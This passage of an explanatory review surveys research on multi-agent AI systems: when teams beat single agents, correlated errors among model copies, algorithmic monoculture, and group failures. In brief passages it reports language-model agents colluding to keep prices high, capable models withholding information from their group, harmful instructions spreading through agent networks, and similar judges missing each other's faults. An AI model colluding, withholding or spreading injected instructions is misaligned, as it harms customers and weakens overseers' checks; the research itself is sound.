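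PlanCraft tasks don't divide like this. To make a stone wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall in three turns. The centralised team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. The first two jobs were unnecessary, because looking up a recipe is instant and every agent could see the inventory. The team used up much of its budget on messages.

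Kim and colleagues gave every system the same prompts and tools and matched their computing budgets, so each agent in a team had a smaller share. Under a fixed budget, they expect that share to become too small for good reasoning once a team has more than three or four agents. But the best size varied in their tests of up to nine agents, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven.

### The 45% rule

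The single agent's score was the most reliable guide to whether a team would help. In the statistical model that Kim and colleagues fitted to their results, adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. They call this capability saturation. A strong agent leaves less room for improvement, but coordination still adds overhead.

The rule correctly predicted whether the best team would beat the single agent in 15 of 16 validation cases on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, but each case covered only 20 tasks, so the individual scores were very uncertain. The paper presents the rule as a practical guide to choosing a system rather than a universal law. The table also shows that a single cutoff can't fully predict how much a team will gain. Teams gained slightly on Workbench even though the single agent already scored well above 45%. On tasks where the single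 agent scored below 45%, the gains ranged from 1.7% to 80.8%.

Luck can also create the appearance of such a rule. Suppose a team and a single agent are equally good, but the single agent happens to do unusually well in one test. The team's gain, which is its score minus the single agent's, will then look small or negative. If the single agent does unusually badly, the team will look good. Over many tests, high single-agent scores will go with low gains even if ability makes no difference. Kim and colleagues predicted the systems' scores rather than the gains, but anyone who plots the gain against the single agent's score has to allow for this effect.

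The evidence changed between versions of the study. A January 2026 Google Research article, also called *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu, 2026), described the first preprint, which covered 180 configurations on four benchmarks. The preprint's statistical model explained about half of the variation in scores (R² = 0.513). A later version covers 260 configurations on six benchmarks, and the R² on data held out from the fit is 0.373, or 0.413 with a different measure of the models' ability.

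The detailed measurements of how the agents coordinated add little to that fit. A simpler version using only the AI model's general capability, the number of tools and the number of agents reaches 0.360. The full statistical model is more useful for ranking systems than for predicting their scores, and it picked the best way to organise the work in 87% of held-out configurations. Those configurations came from the same six benchmarks, so a new kind of task could be harder to predict.

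The later preprint also changes the meaning of the error amplification figures. Kim and Liu originally reported that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times, and they described this as the rate at which one agent's mistake reaches the final result. The preprint keeps both numbers but defines them as the extra computation that coordination failures cause, estimated from records of the agents' tokens.

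Measured by failed tasks, the amplification is only about 1.1 to 1.3. Overall, single agents failed on 53% of tasks and independent agents on 63%, or about 1.2 times as many. An amplification of 17.2 is impossible on this measure, because even a team that failed every task would have less than twice as many failures as the single agents. The results still support having someone check the work, but the risk is far smaller than 17.2 suggests.

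### A test with customers

*Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, October 2026) tested the 45% rule in customer service. The agents handled airline, retail and telecom requests on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which another language model plays the customer. The team consisted of an orchestrator that talked to the customer, an agent that used the database and an adviser on company policy.

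The team could write up to four times as many tokens as a fairly long single-agent conversation used. It still did worse than the single agent in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and request type that passed the study's basic technical checks, and tied in the other. In the 12 combinations used for the main analysis, the team's success rate was 28 percentage points lower on average. The rule predicts that a team will do better when the single agent scores below 45%, but in the two combinations where the single agent's score was clearly below that, the team scored 13 and 22 points lower.

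Most of the loss came from conversations in which the team ran out of tokens. When Yang and Shi removed the token limit, the team matched the single agent's score in one of those two low-scoring combinations, but used 5.5 times as many tokens. In the other, it still lost by 10 points.

However, the team's orchestrator couldn't see the definitions of the database tools, so it often gave orders that the database agent couldn't carry out as written. Only about 25% of its orders to change a record went through exactly as issued. Showing the orchestrator the definitions raised this to 72% in a small trial, but Yang and Shi did not repeat the full experiment with this change. A better-designed team might have lost by less or even won some of the comparisons.

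In the combination where the team had tied, it gained 10 points when a different model played the simulated customer. That was the only clear gain in the study, and it could be due to chance, given the many comparisons. Yang and Shi also tried to measure whether the team's disadvantage grows with the model's ability, but their estimate was too uncertain to tell.

### Do newer models change the result?

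Several of these studies used models that were small or already old when the results appeared. The main results in *PACE* and in the study by Dylan and colleagues came from models with 7 or 8 billion weights. The strongest models in the main experiment by Kim and colleagues were GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Yang and Shi included newer models, such as Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen 3.5, but not the largest ones available in October 2026.

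Kim and colleagues checked their statistical model on newer frontier models, but only for web research. Its predictions of the teams' scores were off by about 6 points on average, and broadly the same kinds of team did better with the newer models.

If the 45% rule holds, a stronger model will need a team for fewer of today's tasks, because a single agent will pass the threshold on more of them. Teams might still help with harder tasks that no single agent does well. Newer models may also be better at delegating and at following another agent's work, which could shift the threshold, but these experiments can't show whether it will.

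### Divided evidence and long research tasks

There is a clearer reason to use a team when no single agent can see all the information it needs. *PACE* includes a test of this, based on a puzzle that psychologists call a hidden profile. Five agents had to choose among four candidates. All of them saw the same four criteria, which favoured the wrong candidate. Six more criteria favoured the right one, but each agent saw only two of these, so the agents had to share what they knew to reach the right answer.

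Debate scored 0.182 on this puzzle, below the 0.250 that an agent choosing at random would have scored and the 0.248 scored by debates with irrelevant messages. Debate did beat a vote among 30 agents with the same partial views, which scored 0.010 with almost as many tokens. A single agent that saw all the evidence scored 0.925 with about a thirtieth of the tokens.

The agents mostly failed to share the evidence. All the agents mentioned both of their private criteria in only 6% of the puzzles. An agent whose four peers all chose the wrong candidate left that choice only 4% of the time. Llama 3.1 8B is a weak model, and a stronger one might share more. Even with a stronger model, an operator who can give one agent all the evidence should try that first.

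Some tasks involve more material than one agent can use well. In 2025, Anthropic described a research system in which a lead agent sends subagents to search different sources at the same time. Yang and Shi cite it as an example of orchestration that reportedly brings large gains but uses many tokens. According to Kim and colleagues, Anthropic said the system used 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat.

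Tran and Kiela read Anthropic's account as attributing much of the advantage to this extra computation. A team may still be a practical way to use more computation for a customer who wants the best possible report. A single agent might not be able to use so many tokens productively, because its context would fill with search results and it would start to miss things. Subagents avoid much of this because they start with fresh contexts. But Anthropic's result can't show how a single agent would have done with the same amount of computation and a good way of managing its notes.

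Teams can also save time, which comparisons based on tokens leave out. If four agents each read a quarter of a company's filings, they may finish much sooner than one agent that reads them all, even if they use more tokens in total. A bank that needs an answer before the market opens might pay for the extra tokens.

### How collaboration breaks down

Cemri and colleagues (2025) sorted failures in multi-agent systems into 14 types, a classification called MAST. Kim and colleagues group these types under three headings: poor specification of the task or the roles, misalignment between agents, and failures to verify the result.

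The customer-service team shows how the first two can combine. By design, the orchestrator didn't have the tool definitions, so 13% of its orders to change a record named a tool that didn't exist, and another 19% gave the tool's inputs the wrong names. The database agent corrected many of these mistakes, but it refused or diverted 41% of the orders, which then had to go back to the orchestrator. The single agent had the tool definitions in its context and could call the tools directly.

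Verification was also weaker than intended. The policy adviser was there partly to prevent wrongful changes to customers' records. Over 1,950 conversations each, the single agents made such a change in 55 and the teams in 43, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The teams failed to make a necessary change in 268 conversations, compared with 126 for the single agents, even without counting conversations that ran out of tokens.

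An orchestrator can reduce some kinds of error. In tests by Kim and colleagues, single agents overlooked something already established in roughly 16% to 25% of cases, compared with 8.3% for centralised teams. But more communication led to errors that a single agent can't make, such as misread messages and conflicts over who does what. These affected 1.8% of cases in centralised teams, 3.2% in decentralised teams and 12.4% in hybrid teams, which had the most complicated communication.

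Similar problems occur in programming. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reports that two models working together did worse than one alone. The large coding projects succeeded with far more agents, but only after their engineers had put a lot of effort into dividing the work and handling conflicts.

A model that is good at a task may still be bad at helping other agents with it. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* tested eight models in a setting where agents lost nothing by sharing information and had instructions to maximise the group's revenue. Groups of OpenAI's o3 reached only 17% of the best possible result, while groups of the weaker o3-mini reached 50%.

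To find out why, the researchers automated one side of the agents' communication, which let them separate agents that couldn't do the task from agents that didn't cooperate. Several capable models withheld information even though they gained nothing by it. Small rewards for sharing improved these models' results, while explicit rules for communication roughly doubled the performance of models that lacked the skill.

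## Why do copies make the same mistakes at the same time?

Suppose a thousand small companies use copies of one AI model to run their payrolls. The developer finished training the model in January, and in April the government changes a tax threshold. Any copy that relies on what it learned in training will apply the old threshold, so hundreds of companies may send out wrong payslips on the same morning.

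One cause is the shared weights, which carry the outdated fact into every session. Similar prompts are another cause. If all the companies bought the same payroll product, every copy starts with the same instructions, and one ambiguous sentence can mislead them all. The copies may also share sources of information. A copy that looks up the threshold online will avoid the outdated figure, but if the top search result is wrong, every copy that reads it will be wrong too.

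Copies that are alike can fail at the same time more often without failing more on average. If each of a thousand copies fails on 1% of days, the average is ten failures a day however alike they are. If the failures are independent, most days will have between 4 and 16, which a small support team can handle. If the copies always fail together, all thousand will fail on about one day in a hundred, and none will fail on the other days.

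### A thousand copies, or about three

Statisticians measure how similar the copies' errors are with a correlation, written ρ (rho). It is 0 if knowing one copy's error doesn't help predict another's, and 1 if their errors rise and fall exactly together.

Suppose N copies each estimate the cost of repairing a bridge, and an engineer averages the estimates. Each estimate's error has a variance of s², which measures how widely the errors spread, and the average correlation between two copies' errors is ρ. The variance of the sum of the errors has two parts:

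- Each of the N errors contributes its own variance, which makes N × s².
- Each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs contributes ρ × s², because errors in the same direction add up instead of cancelling.

The average is the sum divided by N, so its variance is the variance of the sum divided by N²:

s²/N + (N − 1)ρs²/N = (1 − ρ)s²/N + ρs²

Adding copies shrinks (1 − ρ)s²/N towards zero, but ρs² stays the same however many copies the engineer runs.

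With n independent copies, the variance of the average would be s²/n. Setting this equal to the result above gives the effective number of copies, n = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ). If ρ is 0.3, a thousand copies carry as much information as about 3.3 independent ones.

| Copies | Effective number if ρ = 0.05 | If ρ = 0.3 | If ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

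The effective number of independent estimates can never exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the copies' errors. If a single estimate of a bridge's cost is typically wrong by $10 million, the average of a thousand estimates would be wrong by about $300,000 if their errors were independent, but by about $5.5 million if the correlation were 0.3.

### Votes and reviews

Majority voting has a similar limit. Suppose copies answer yes-or-no questions and each is right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority vote among 11 copies is right 92% of the time.

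Now suppose some questions are hard for every copy. Each copy has a 20% chance of being right on these questions, which make up a fifth of the total, and an 82.5% chance on the rest. Each copy is still right 70% of the time overall, but the correlation between two copies' mistakes is now about 0.3.

| Copies voting | Vote is right if errors are independent | Vote is right if ρ is about 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
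| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 11 | 92% | 80% |
| 101 | Over 99.99% | 80% |

A majority vote among the copies is almost always right on easy questions but almost always wrong on hard ones. Adding copies makes the wrong answers look better supported, so a user who treats a large majority as a sign of confidence will be misled on the hard questions.

Correlation affects copies that check each other's work even more. Suppose a copy makes a certain mistake with probability p, and a second copy misses it whenever it would have made the same mistake. The chance that the mistake gets past both is p² + ρp(1 − p), where ρ is the correlation between the copies' mistakes. If p is 10%, that chance is 1% for independent copies and 3.7% at a correlation of 0.3. If p is 1%, independent copies let through one mistake per 10,000 tasks, and correlated copies let through about 31. Correlation therefore multiplies the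 rate of undetected mistakes most when mistakes are rare, which is also when operators are most likely to trust a second check.

### Do different models make different mistakes?

An operator might try to avoid shared mistakes by choosing a reviewer from another developer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (a different team from the one behind the 45% rule) tested this approach in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), using the recorded answers of more than 350 models to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. They looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. Two good models will agree on many right answers anyway, so agreement on wrong ones is a better sign that they share faults.

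On Helm, a leaderboard with 71 models and 14,042 questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. If they had picked at random among the three wrong options, they would have matched 33% of the time. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

Some pairs agreed much more often. On Helm, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, so a buyer who chose these two for variety would have got almost none. Kim, Garg and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models.

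More accurate models made more similar errors. In a statistical model of Helm results, two models from different companies, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, give the same wrong answer on about 74% of the questions they both get wrong. Coming from the same company adds only about 2 percentage points. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, a shared company added nearly 7 points and a shared base architecture nearly 8.

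Part of this pattern may come from the questions. A strong model mostly fails on questions with one especially tempting wrong answer, and another strong model may choose the same one. A mistake in the answer key would also make good models appear to make the same mistake. The researchers acknowledge that their measure doesn't account for how close a wrong answer is to the truth or how hard the question is.

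Shared errors also distort grading, because developers often use one model to mark another's answers. Suppose a judge model is right on 80 of 100 questions and the model it marks is right on 60. Both are right on 55 and both are wrong on 15. The judge accepts any answer that matches its own. If their wrong answers match a third of the time, as they would by chance on four-option questions, the judge accepts 5 wrong answers and rejects 5 right ones, so the score is still 60. If their wrong answers match 60% of the time, the judge accepts 9 wrong answers and the score rises to 64.

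In the Helm data, judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, particularly those from the same provider or family, and underrated more accurate models. Goel, Struber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied the same bias with a measure of similarity that also uses the probabilities a model assigns to each option. They too found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. A developer that relies on strong models to supervise other strong models may therefore miss more faults than the judges' accuracy suggests.

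Evidence about open-ended writing is more disputed. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argued that language models produce very similar answers even when a request has no single right answer, and described this as a long-term threat to human creativity. In its best-known example, the models' metaphors for time fell into two clusters. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) reanalysed those metaphors in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind* and found that several methods contradicted the two-cluster description.

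They also objected that the overall claim rests on comparing answers to the same prompt with answers to unrelated prompts. Any two answers to "Write a metaphor involving time" will have more in common with each other than with a recipe. Some similarity remained after they accounted for this, and they left open whether the hivemind is real.

### Seven models in 64 trading scenarios

Multiple-choice tests can't show how similarly models act. Ross, So and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* by asking seven models to trade an asset in 64 invented scenarios. The scenarios differed in the asset's recent trend, its volatility, the analysts' views, and the gap between its price and its true value. The researchers gave each scenario to each model five times and averaged its trades.

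A sensible trader buys when the price is below the true value, so it is no cause for concern when models all do this. The researchers therefore estimated how strongly each model responded to the gap between price and value, subtracted that response from its trades and compared what was left. If the price is $100 and the value $120, for example, they removed the buying explained by the $20 difference and kept any extra buying prompted by analysts' enthusiasm.

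Among the 21 pairs formed by the seven models, leftover behaviour was more strongly correlated in pairs with higher average capability, whether the researchers measured capability by an academic test (p < 0.001) or by users' votes in a public comparison (p = 0.001). Having the same provider made no significant difference. The variance of a single model's leftover behaviour was 0.021, and averaging over any number of models could not bring it below 0.010. By the formula above, averaging just two independent models would reduce the variance to about that limit.

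Ross and colleagues conclude that buying models from more providers "does not address the dominant driver" of correlated failures, but they have little evidence about providers. The paper lists eight models, two from each of four companies, so any seven of them contain only three pairs from the same company. With so few pairs, the study could miss even a sizeable effect of sharing a provider, and the much larger leaderboard study did find one.

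The link with capability is stronger, but it is less certain than the p-values suggest, because each model appears in six of the 21 pairs and one unusual model can shift all six. Averaging five trades also removes some of the random variation between runs, so single copies would probably be less correlated than these averages. The leftover behaviour includes correct decisions as well as errors, so if several models correctly identify a falling trend and sell, that counts towards the correlation too.

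### Markets filled with one model

In a separate experiment, the same researchers simulated markets that mixed copies of one AI model with traders that bought and sold at random. Each market ran for 100 rounds. The asset's true value jumped from 100 to 120 about a third of the way through, then fell to 90 after two thirds. They measured how far the price strayed from the true value as AI traders replaced random ones.

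When the signal of the asset's value was accurate, the average pricing error fell steadily as the share of AI traders grew, for all three models tested. When every trader was an AI, the average error was about 1.3 with Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.7 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.1 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet was the most capable of the three by both measures, but it traded the most cautiously, so it corrected the price more slowly. Agreement among copies helped here because they all pushed the price in the right direction.

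Next, the researchers gave every trader eight comments in each round, all claiming that the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high and telling traders to use a lower one. Prices then became less accurate as AI traders joined. In markets with only AI traders, the error was five to seven times as large as in markets with only random traders. The share of AI traders' orders that moved the price towards the true value fell from 100% with mixed, neutral comments to between 42% and 68% with the false comments (68% for Gemini, 54% for Haiku and 42% for Sonnet).

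No market contained more than one model, so these markets can't show that the correlation between different models causes a crash. They also can't separate the effect of shared weights from the effect of shared comments, because a varied group of models or people might also have obeyed eight unanimous instructions. Running a mixed market with the same comments, and a one-model market in which each copy read different news, would help.

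The researchers ran each market only five times with accurate information and three times with the comments. The difference in price accuracy is probably too large to be due to chance, but so few runs give a poor estimate of how often an extreme result would occur. The market was also simpler than a real one. It had one asset, a true value that trading couldn't affect, and no traders who learned to profit from the AI traders' mistakes. The researchers changed the share of AI traders but not the total number of traders, so they haven't yet tested the prediction that the shared error won't average out in a larger population.

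### The monoculture argument

Researchers were concerned about many decision-makers using one algorithm before today's language models existed. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) took the term "monoculture" from farming, where one disease can destroy a field of identical plants. They proved that a group can end up worse off when everyone adopts the same algorithm, even if that algorithm is more accurate than any method it replaces.

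In an invented example, two firms each hire one person from a large pool that contains one outstanding applicant, and chance decides which firm chooses first. Each firm's own recruiter ranks the outstanding applicant first half the time. An algorithm does so 60% of the time, and it ranks that applicant second in 30% of the cases where it fails.

If both firms rely on their recruiters, one of them hires the outstanding applicant 75% of the time, because the second recruiter independently assesses anyone the first has missed. If both use the algorithm, the figure is 72%, because the second firm works from the same ranking, including any mistake in it.

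Yet each firm has a reason to choose the algorithm. A firm that switches while its rival keeps its recruiter raises its chance of getting the outstanding applicant from 37.5% to 45%. Once both have switched, a firm that went back to its recruiter would lower its chance from 36% to about 35%. If each firm chooses the tool that is best for itself, the two together therefore do worse than if both had kept their recruiters.

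The loss in this example is small, and may be small more generally. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the most that a similar hiring market could lose when self-interested firms rely on the same advice. It concludes that monoculture "seems to not pose a grave risk" to overall welfare in that setting, and leaves other models of monoculture for future work.

Kim, Garg and colleagues tested the argument with real CVs. They had 20 language models rate 60 applicants for jobs, then simulated firms that each interviewed the top quarter. When 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms' rankings had been unrelated, the figure would have been 0.3%. If all the firms had used one model for the same job description, they would have picked the same quarter and rejected the other 75%. Some of those applicants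 may have been unsuitable.

However, the result changed when firms were filling jobs instead of offering interviews, and each could hire only one person. Applicants who were hired did best when every firm used the same model, because the favoured applicants received many offers and could take the one they liked most. Sending 30 applications instead of one doubled an applicant's chance of a job when firms shared a model, compared with a sevenfold increase when firms chose at random. People with less time to apply were therefore at less of a disadvantage when firms shared a model.

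The firms did worst with a single shared model and best with the latest model from each of five companies. Those five models made more correlated errors than randomly selected models did, but they were also more accurate, which mattered more.

### What sameness makes easier

A tester can learn a good deal about a thousand copies from one well-designed test, whereas a thousand human payroll clerks would each need a separate test. The variance formula also implies that asking more and more copies the same question soon stops being informative. Testers learn more by varying the questions and contexts.

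A repair reaches every copy as easily as the shop's new refund policy did in the earlier example. A fault is also easier to notice when all the copies fail together, since a thousand wrong payslips in one morning will attract more attention than one a day for three years. But a faulty repair reaches every copy just as quickly, so the company may want to try each repair on a small share of sessions first.

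Copies also share correct answers, because they have the same skills. Shared mistakes matter much more when a publisher's copies all check the same manual than when they translate a thousand separate manuals. With separate manuals, the publisher has about the same number of errors to correct whether or not the mistakes occur together. But when copies checking the same manual miss the same errors, the publisher loses most of the protection it is paying for.

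*Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's January 2026 description of the values and behaviour it wants its models to have, warns that Claude's "errors can compound or be duplicated across conversations" in ways that may be harder to correct than one person's mistakes. This is one reason Anthropic wants Claude to favour conventional, expected behaviour and to raise concerns rather than take drastic action alone.

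The constitution also asks Claude to imagine a thousand different people sending the same message, and to treat its reply as a policy for all of them. Copies that receive the same request tend to reply alike, so a decision made in one conversation effectively applies to many. Anthropic applies similar reasoning to opinions. Claude talks with so many people at once that nudging them towards its own views could make a whole society's views more uniform.

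### Can operators make copies less alike?

Changing the prompt is the easiest way to try to vary a model's answers. Schaeffer and colleagues found that suitable prompts reliably increased the measured variety of open-ended answers. But according to Kim, Garg and colleagues, Wu and colleagues (2024) found that changing the prompt or the temperature did not restore the variety missing from one model's output, such as the code it wrote. The studies used different tasks and measures, so both may be right.

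Copies can word their answers differently and still make the same mistakes. An operator could tell ten copies to answer as an accountant, a lawyer, a sceptic and so on, and get ten differently phrased explanations of the same outdated tax threshold. A prompt is more likely to help if it gives a copy different information or a different method, for example by telling it to start from the official tax tables.

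There is less evidence on fine-tuning (training an existing model further). One pair of models on the Helm leaderboard suggests that it can leave old mistakes in place. Meta built one of them, a version of Llama that can also read images, from the other, a related text-only model. When both were wrong, they gave the same answer 97% of the time. Wu and colleagues found less variety in models trained on human preferences. Neither result covers training meant to make copies differ, which Ross and colleagues list as an open question.

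Using several models can help, but only with the part of an error that comes from the weights. Ross and colleagues divide a trader's leftover behaviour into a part shared by copies of one model, a part that comes from shared circumstances and a part unique to each trader. Suppose these make up 20%, 10% and 70% of the variance, which gives copies of one model a correlation of 0.3. The effective number of copies for a thousand traders would then be:

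| | All read the same sources | Each reads separate sources |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 3.3 | 5 |
| Ten models, 100 copies of each | 8.3 | 48 |

Changing only the models or only the sources achieves fairly little, because the other cause of shared mistakes remains. Changing both achieves far more. But the calculation assumes that different models have unrelated habits, and the leaderboards and trading scenarios both suggest that their habits are related. The real gain from using ten models would therefore be smaller.

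Variety can also reduce accuracy. Averaging cannot reduce the error below ρs², so a model with a higher correlation can still be the better choice if its individual errors are small enough. If s² is 1 and ρ is 0.3, the remaining variance is 0.3. A better model with an s² of 0.5 and a ρ of 0.5 leaves 0.25. An operator who replaces strong models with weaker ones to get more variety could get worse results, as the firms in the hiring simulation would have.

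A check that doesn't use a language model avoids much of this trade-off. The payroll company could run an ordinary program that compares the threshold used in every payslip with the one the government publishes. This would catch the outdated figure in all thousand companies' payslips, but only if someone had thought to check the threshold.

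## How can agents that behave well alone go wrong as a group?

The payroll copies could all make the same mistake without exchanging a message. Agents that affect one another can also fail in ways that none of them would alone. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment on this with two versions of GPT-3.5 in simulated traffic. The researchers trained one version on American rules, which tell drivers to move to the right for an emergency vehicle, and the other on Indian rules, which tell them to move to the left. Either rule clears a path if everyone follows it. Together, the two versions failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

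A test of either version alone would probably have found nothing wrong. When an agent is tested alone, the tester chooses what it sees. In a group, other agents produce many of its inputs, and its output changes what they do next. In the earlier example of two agents in one project folder, a test of the cleaning agent would not have included another agent that kept adding unused code. *Agentic Microphysics* (Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) argues that safety research must therefore study the rules of interaction, such as who can read whose messages, in what order agents act and what they remember.

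Testing every combination of agents is impractical. Ten kinds of agent form 45 pairs, 120 triples and 1,013 groups of two or more. If the order in which three agents act matters, the 120 triples become 720 cases. Varying the number of copies adds more combinations, since a group can contain a hundred copies of one kind and a single copy of another.

The number of cases to test grows much faster when agents remember past exchanges. Suppose an agent remembers its last five exchanges, and in each one it and its partner each picked one of ten words. Each exchange has 100 possible outcomes, so the agent's memory could hold any one of 100^5, or ten billion, histories. A test that starts with an empty memory covers none of them. Most are probably harmless, but a tester can't easily tell in advance which ones matter.

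### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues divide group failures by what the agents want and whether people want them to cooperate. In miscoordination, the agents share a goal but choose actions that don't fit together, like the two drivers. This should become rarer as agents get better at communicating, but they may have no time to talk or may not realise that they need to coordinate.

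Conflict is a failure in which agents with partly different goals reach a result that could have been better for some of them without being worse for any. Piatti and colleagues (2024) tested 15 language models on sharing a fishing lake, a pasture and a limit on pollution. Even the most advanced models kept the shared resource from collapsing in only 54% of cases.

Agents that could each fish a lake sustainably alone can empty it together. Suppose a lake holds at most 100 tonnes of fish, and whatever remains at the end of each month doubles, up to that limit. One agent could take 15 tonnes a month forever. If five agents each take 15, only 25 tonnes remain, which grow to 50, and the agents empty the lake in the second month. If each took 10 tonnes instead, all five could continue indefinitely.

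Collusion is cooperation that people don't want because it harms them or others. From 2017, many German petrol stations adopted programs that set prices automatically. Assad and colleagues (2020) found that adoption raised profit margins by 28% in markets with two competitors, and by 9% across markets with any competition. Hammond and colleagues say the results strongly suggest that the programs adapted their strategies to collude.

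Pricing programs can do this without exchanging messages. If a rival matches every price cut almost immediately, a cut wins few customers, and a program that learns from its profits will stop making cuts. The petrol stations' programs were much simpler than language models, but Pierucci and colleagues cite a similar result from a simulated market, where language-model agents learned to divide products between them and keep profits above the competitive level without being told to collude.

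Hammond and colleagues point out that conflict and collusion come from what the agents are trying to achieve, so making agents more capable may not help and could make these failures worse.

### Seven risk factors

Hammond and colleagues also describe seven conditions that make group failures more likely. One is information asymmetry, where agents know different things. For example, a seller's agent might accept anything above $80 and a buyer's agent might pay up to $100, but neither knows the other's limit. If the seller's agent holds out for $95 and the buyer's for $85, the buyer and seller lose a deal that would have left them $20 better off in total. Each agent has a good reason to hide its limit, so better reasoning alone would not necessarily save the deal.

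Agents can also fail to reach a deal because one may not believe that the other will keep its promise. Agents that can bind themselves to a promise avoid this, but they can also bind themselves to a threat. The Soviet Union's Perimeter system, often called "Dead Hand", was meant to guarantee nuclear retaliation if the country's leaders were incapacitated. The threat was believable because the system was largely automatic and hard to stop, which also left little chance to correct a mistake.

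Selection affects which kinds of agent survive. Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had agents play a repeated game in which they could cooperate or act selfishly, and let each new generation inherit successful strategies from the last. Groups of Claude agents cooperated about 80% to 90% of the time throughout. Groups of GPT-4 agents started at about 70% and declined, and groups of Gemini agents often fell below 60%. A test of one generation would not have shown the GPT-4 groups' decline. These are old models, so the ranking may no longer hold.

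Destabilising dynamics arise when agents keep reacting to each other. In 2011, two simple pricing programs on Amazon raised the price of a biology textbook to about $24 million. Suppose one seller always charges 1% less than its rival, and the rival always charges 25% more than the first seller. Each rule might look reasonable on its own, but together they multiply the price by 0.99 × 1.25, or about 1.24, every round. A $50 book would pass $24 million after 62 rounds.

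Automated traders reacted to each other on a far larger scale in the "flash crash" of May 2010, when the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Later studies concluded that high-frequency trading programs contributed to the crash but did not cause it.

An attacker who compromises one agent may reach others through it. Gu and colleagues (2024) found that harmful instructions could spread from a single agent through a simulated network of up to a million agents, and that the number of steps grew only with the logarithm of the network's size. If the number of affected agents doubled at each step, for example, it would pass a million in 20 steps.

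Emergent agency means that a group acquires a goal or ability that none of its members has. Hammond and colleagues imagine moderation programs on a social network that each try to increase engagement or remove unpopular posts, but together gradually shift users' political views. In February 2025, before the July 2026 incident at OpenAI, they knew of no real case of collective agency among advanced AI agents. But they count the German petrol stations as an example of this risk factor, though the programs there were much simpler.

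The remaining factor is network effects, in which the connections between agents change how the whole group behaves. Examples include mistakes that copies share and errors that spread from agent to agent.

### How one error spreads

Errors can build up along a chain of agents even when each agent gets nearly everything right. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles, such as a humorous style or one suited to teenagers. After each rewrite, the model answered ten factual questions about the original article, using only the new version. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% at the start to under 60% by the eighth rewrite.

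If every rewrite did equal damage, each lost only about 6% of the remaining correct answers. An editor who checked one rewrite might well have accepted it. Some of the decline probably came from details omitted in the new style, and omissions are less serious than false statements.

In a network, several agents may read each message, so one error can produce many more. The spread depends on R, the average number of new faulty messages that each faulty message causes. One error leads to R faulty messages in the next round, R² in the round after that, and so on. If R is below 1, the total, including the first error, approaches 1 / (1 − R).

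| Rounds | Total faulty messages if R = 0.8 | If R = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 3.7 | 9.9 |
| 10 | 4.6 | 32 |
| 20 | 5.0 | 225 |
| 30 | 5.0 | 1,419 |

If each faulty message causes an average of 0.8 more, the error dies out after about five faulty messages on average, but if each causes 1.2 more, the error keeps spreading until most of the agents it can reach have it.

Adding agents can make errors spread even if each agent is as reliable as before. Suppose each agent that reads a faulty message has a 20% chance of repeating the error. If four agents read each message, R, the average number of agents that repeat each error, is 4 × 0.2, or 0.8, and errors tend to die out. If six agents read each message, R is 1.2, and errors tend to spread. An operator could cause this change by adding two readers, and would still measure the same 20% when testing a single agent. A check that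 stops a third of the faulty messages would bring R back down to 0.8.

A short trial of the whole group could also fail to reveal the danger. With six readers and independent errors, about 63% of single errors would die out by chance even though R is 1.2, so an engineer who planted one error in each of three trials would see all three die out about a quarter of the time.

More connections can also help agents catch errors. In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had groups of agents schedule meetings while some spread false claims, such as that a colleague was away all week. When each of these agents made a claim about a different colleague, few others believed it in well-connected networks, where they could easily check with someone nearby. When several agents repeated the same claim, belief usually rose roughly in line with their number.

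### Agreeing on a letter

A group can also develop a preference that its members don't seem to have. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) studied this with a game in which two randomly paired agents each choose a letter from a list of ten. Both gain points if the letters match and lose points if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five exchanges. The researchers did not tell the agents they were part of a larger group, and they shuffled the list every time so that its order could not favour any letter.

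The experiments tested four models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of Llama, in groups of 24 agents. Every group eventually agreed on a single letter. Three of the models took about 15 rounds, and the oldest, Llama 2, took longer. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement, as did groups choosing from 26 letters.

Some letters won much more often than others. To find out whether individual agents already preferred those letters, the researchers looked at the agents' first choices, when they had no memory. Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 already favoured some letters. Llama 2 and Claude showed no statistically significant preference (p = 0.100 and p = 0.410), yet their groups favoured particular letters.

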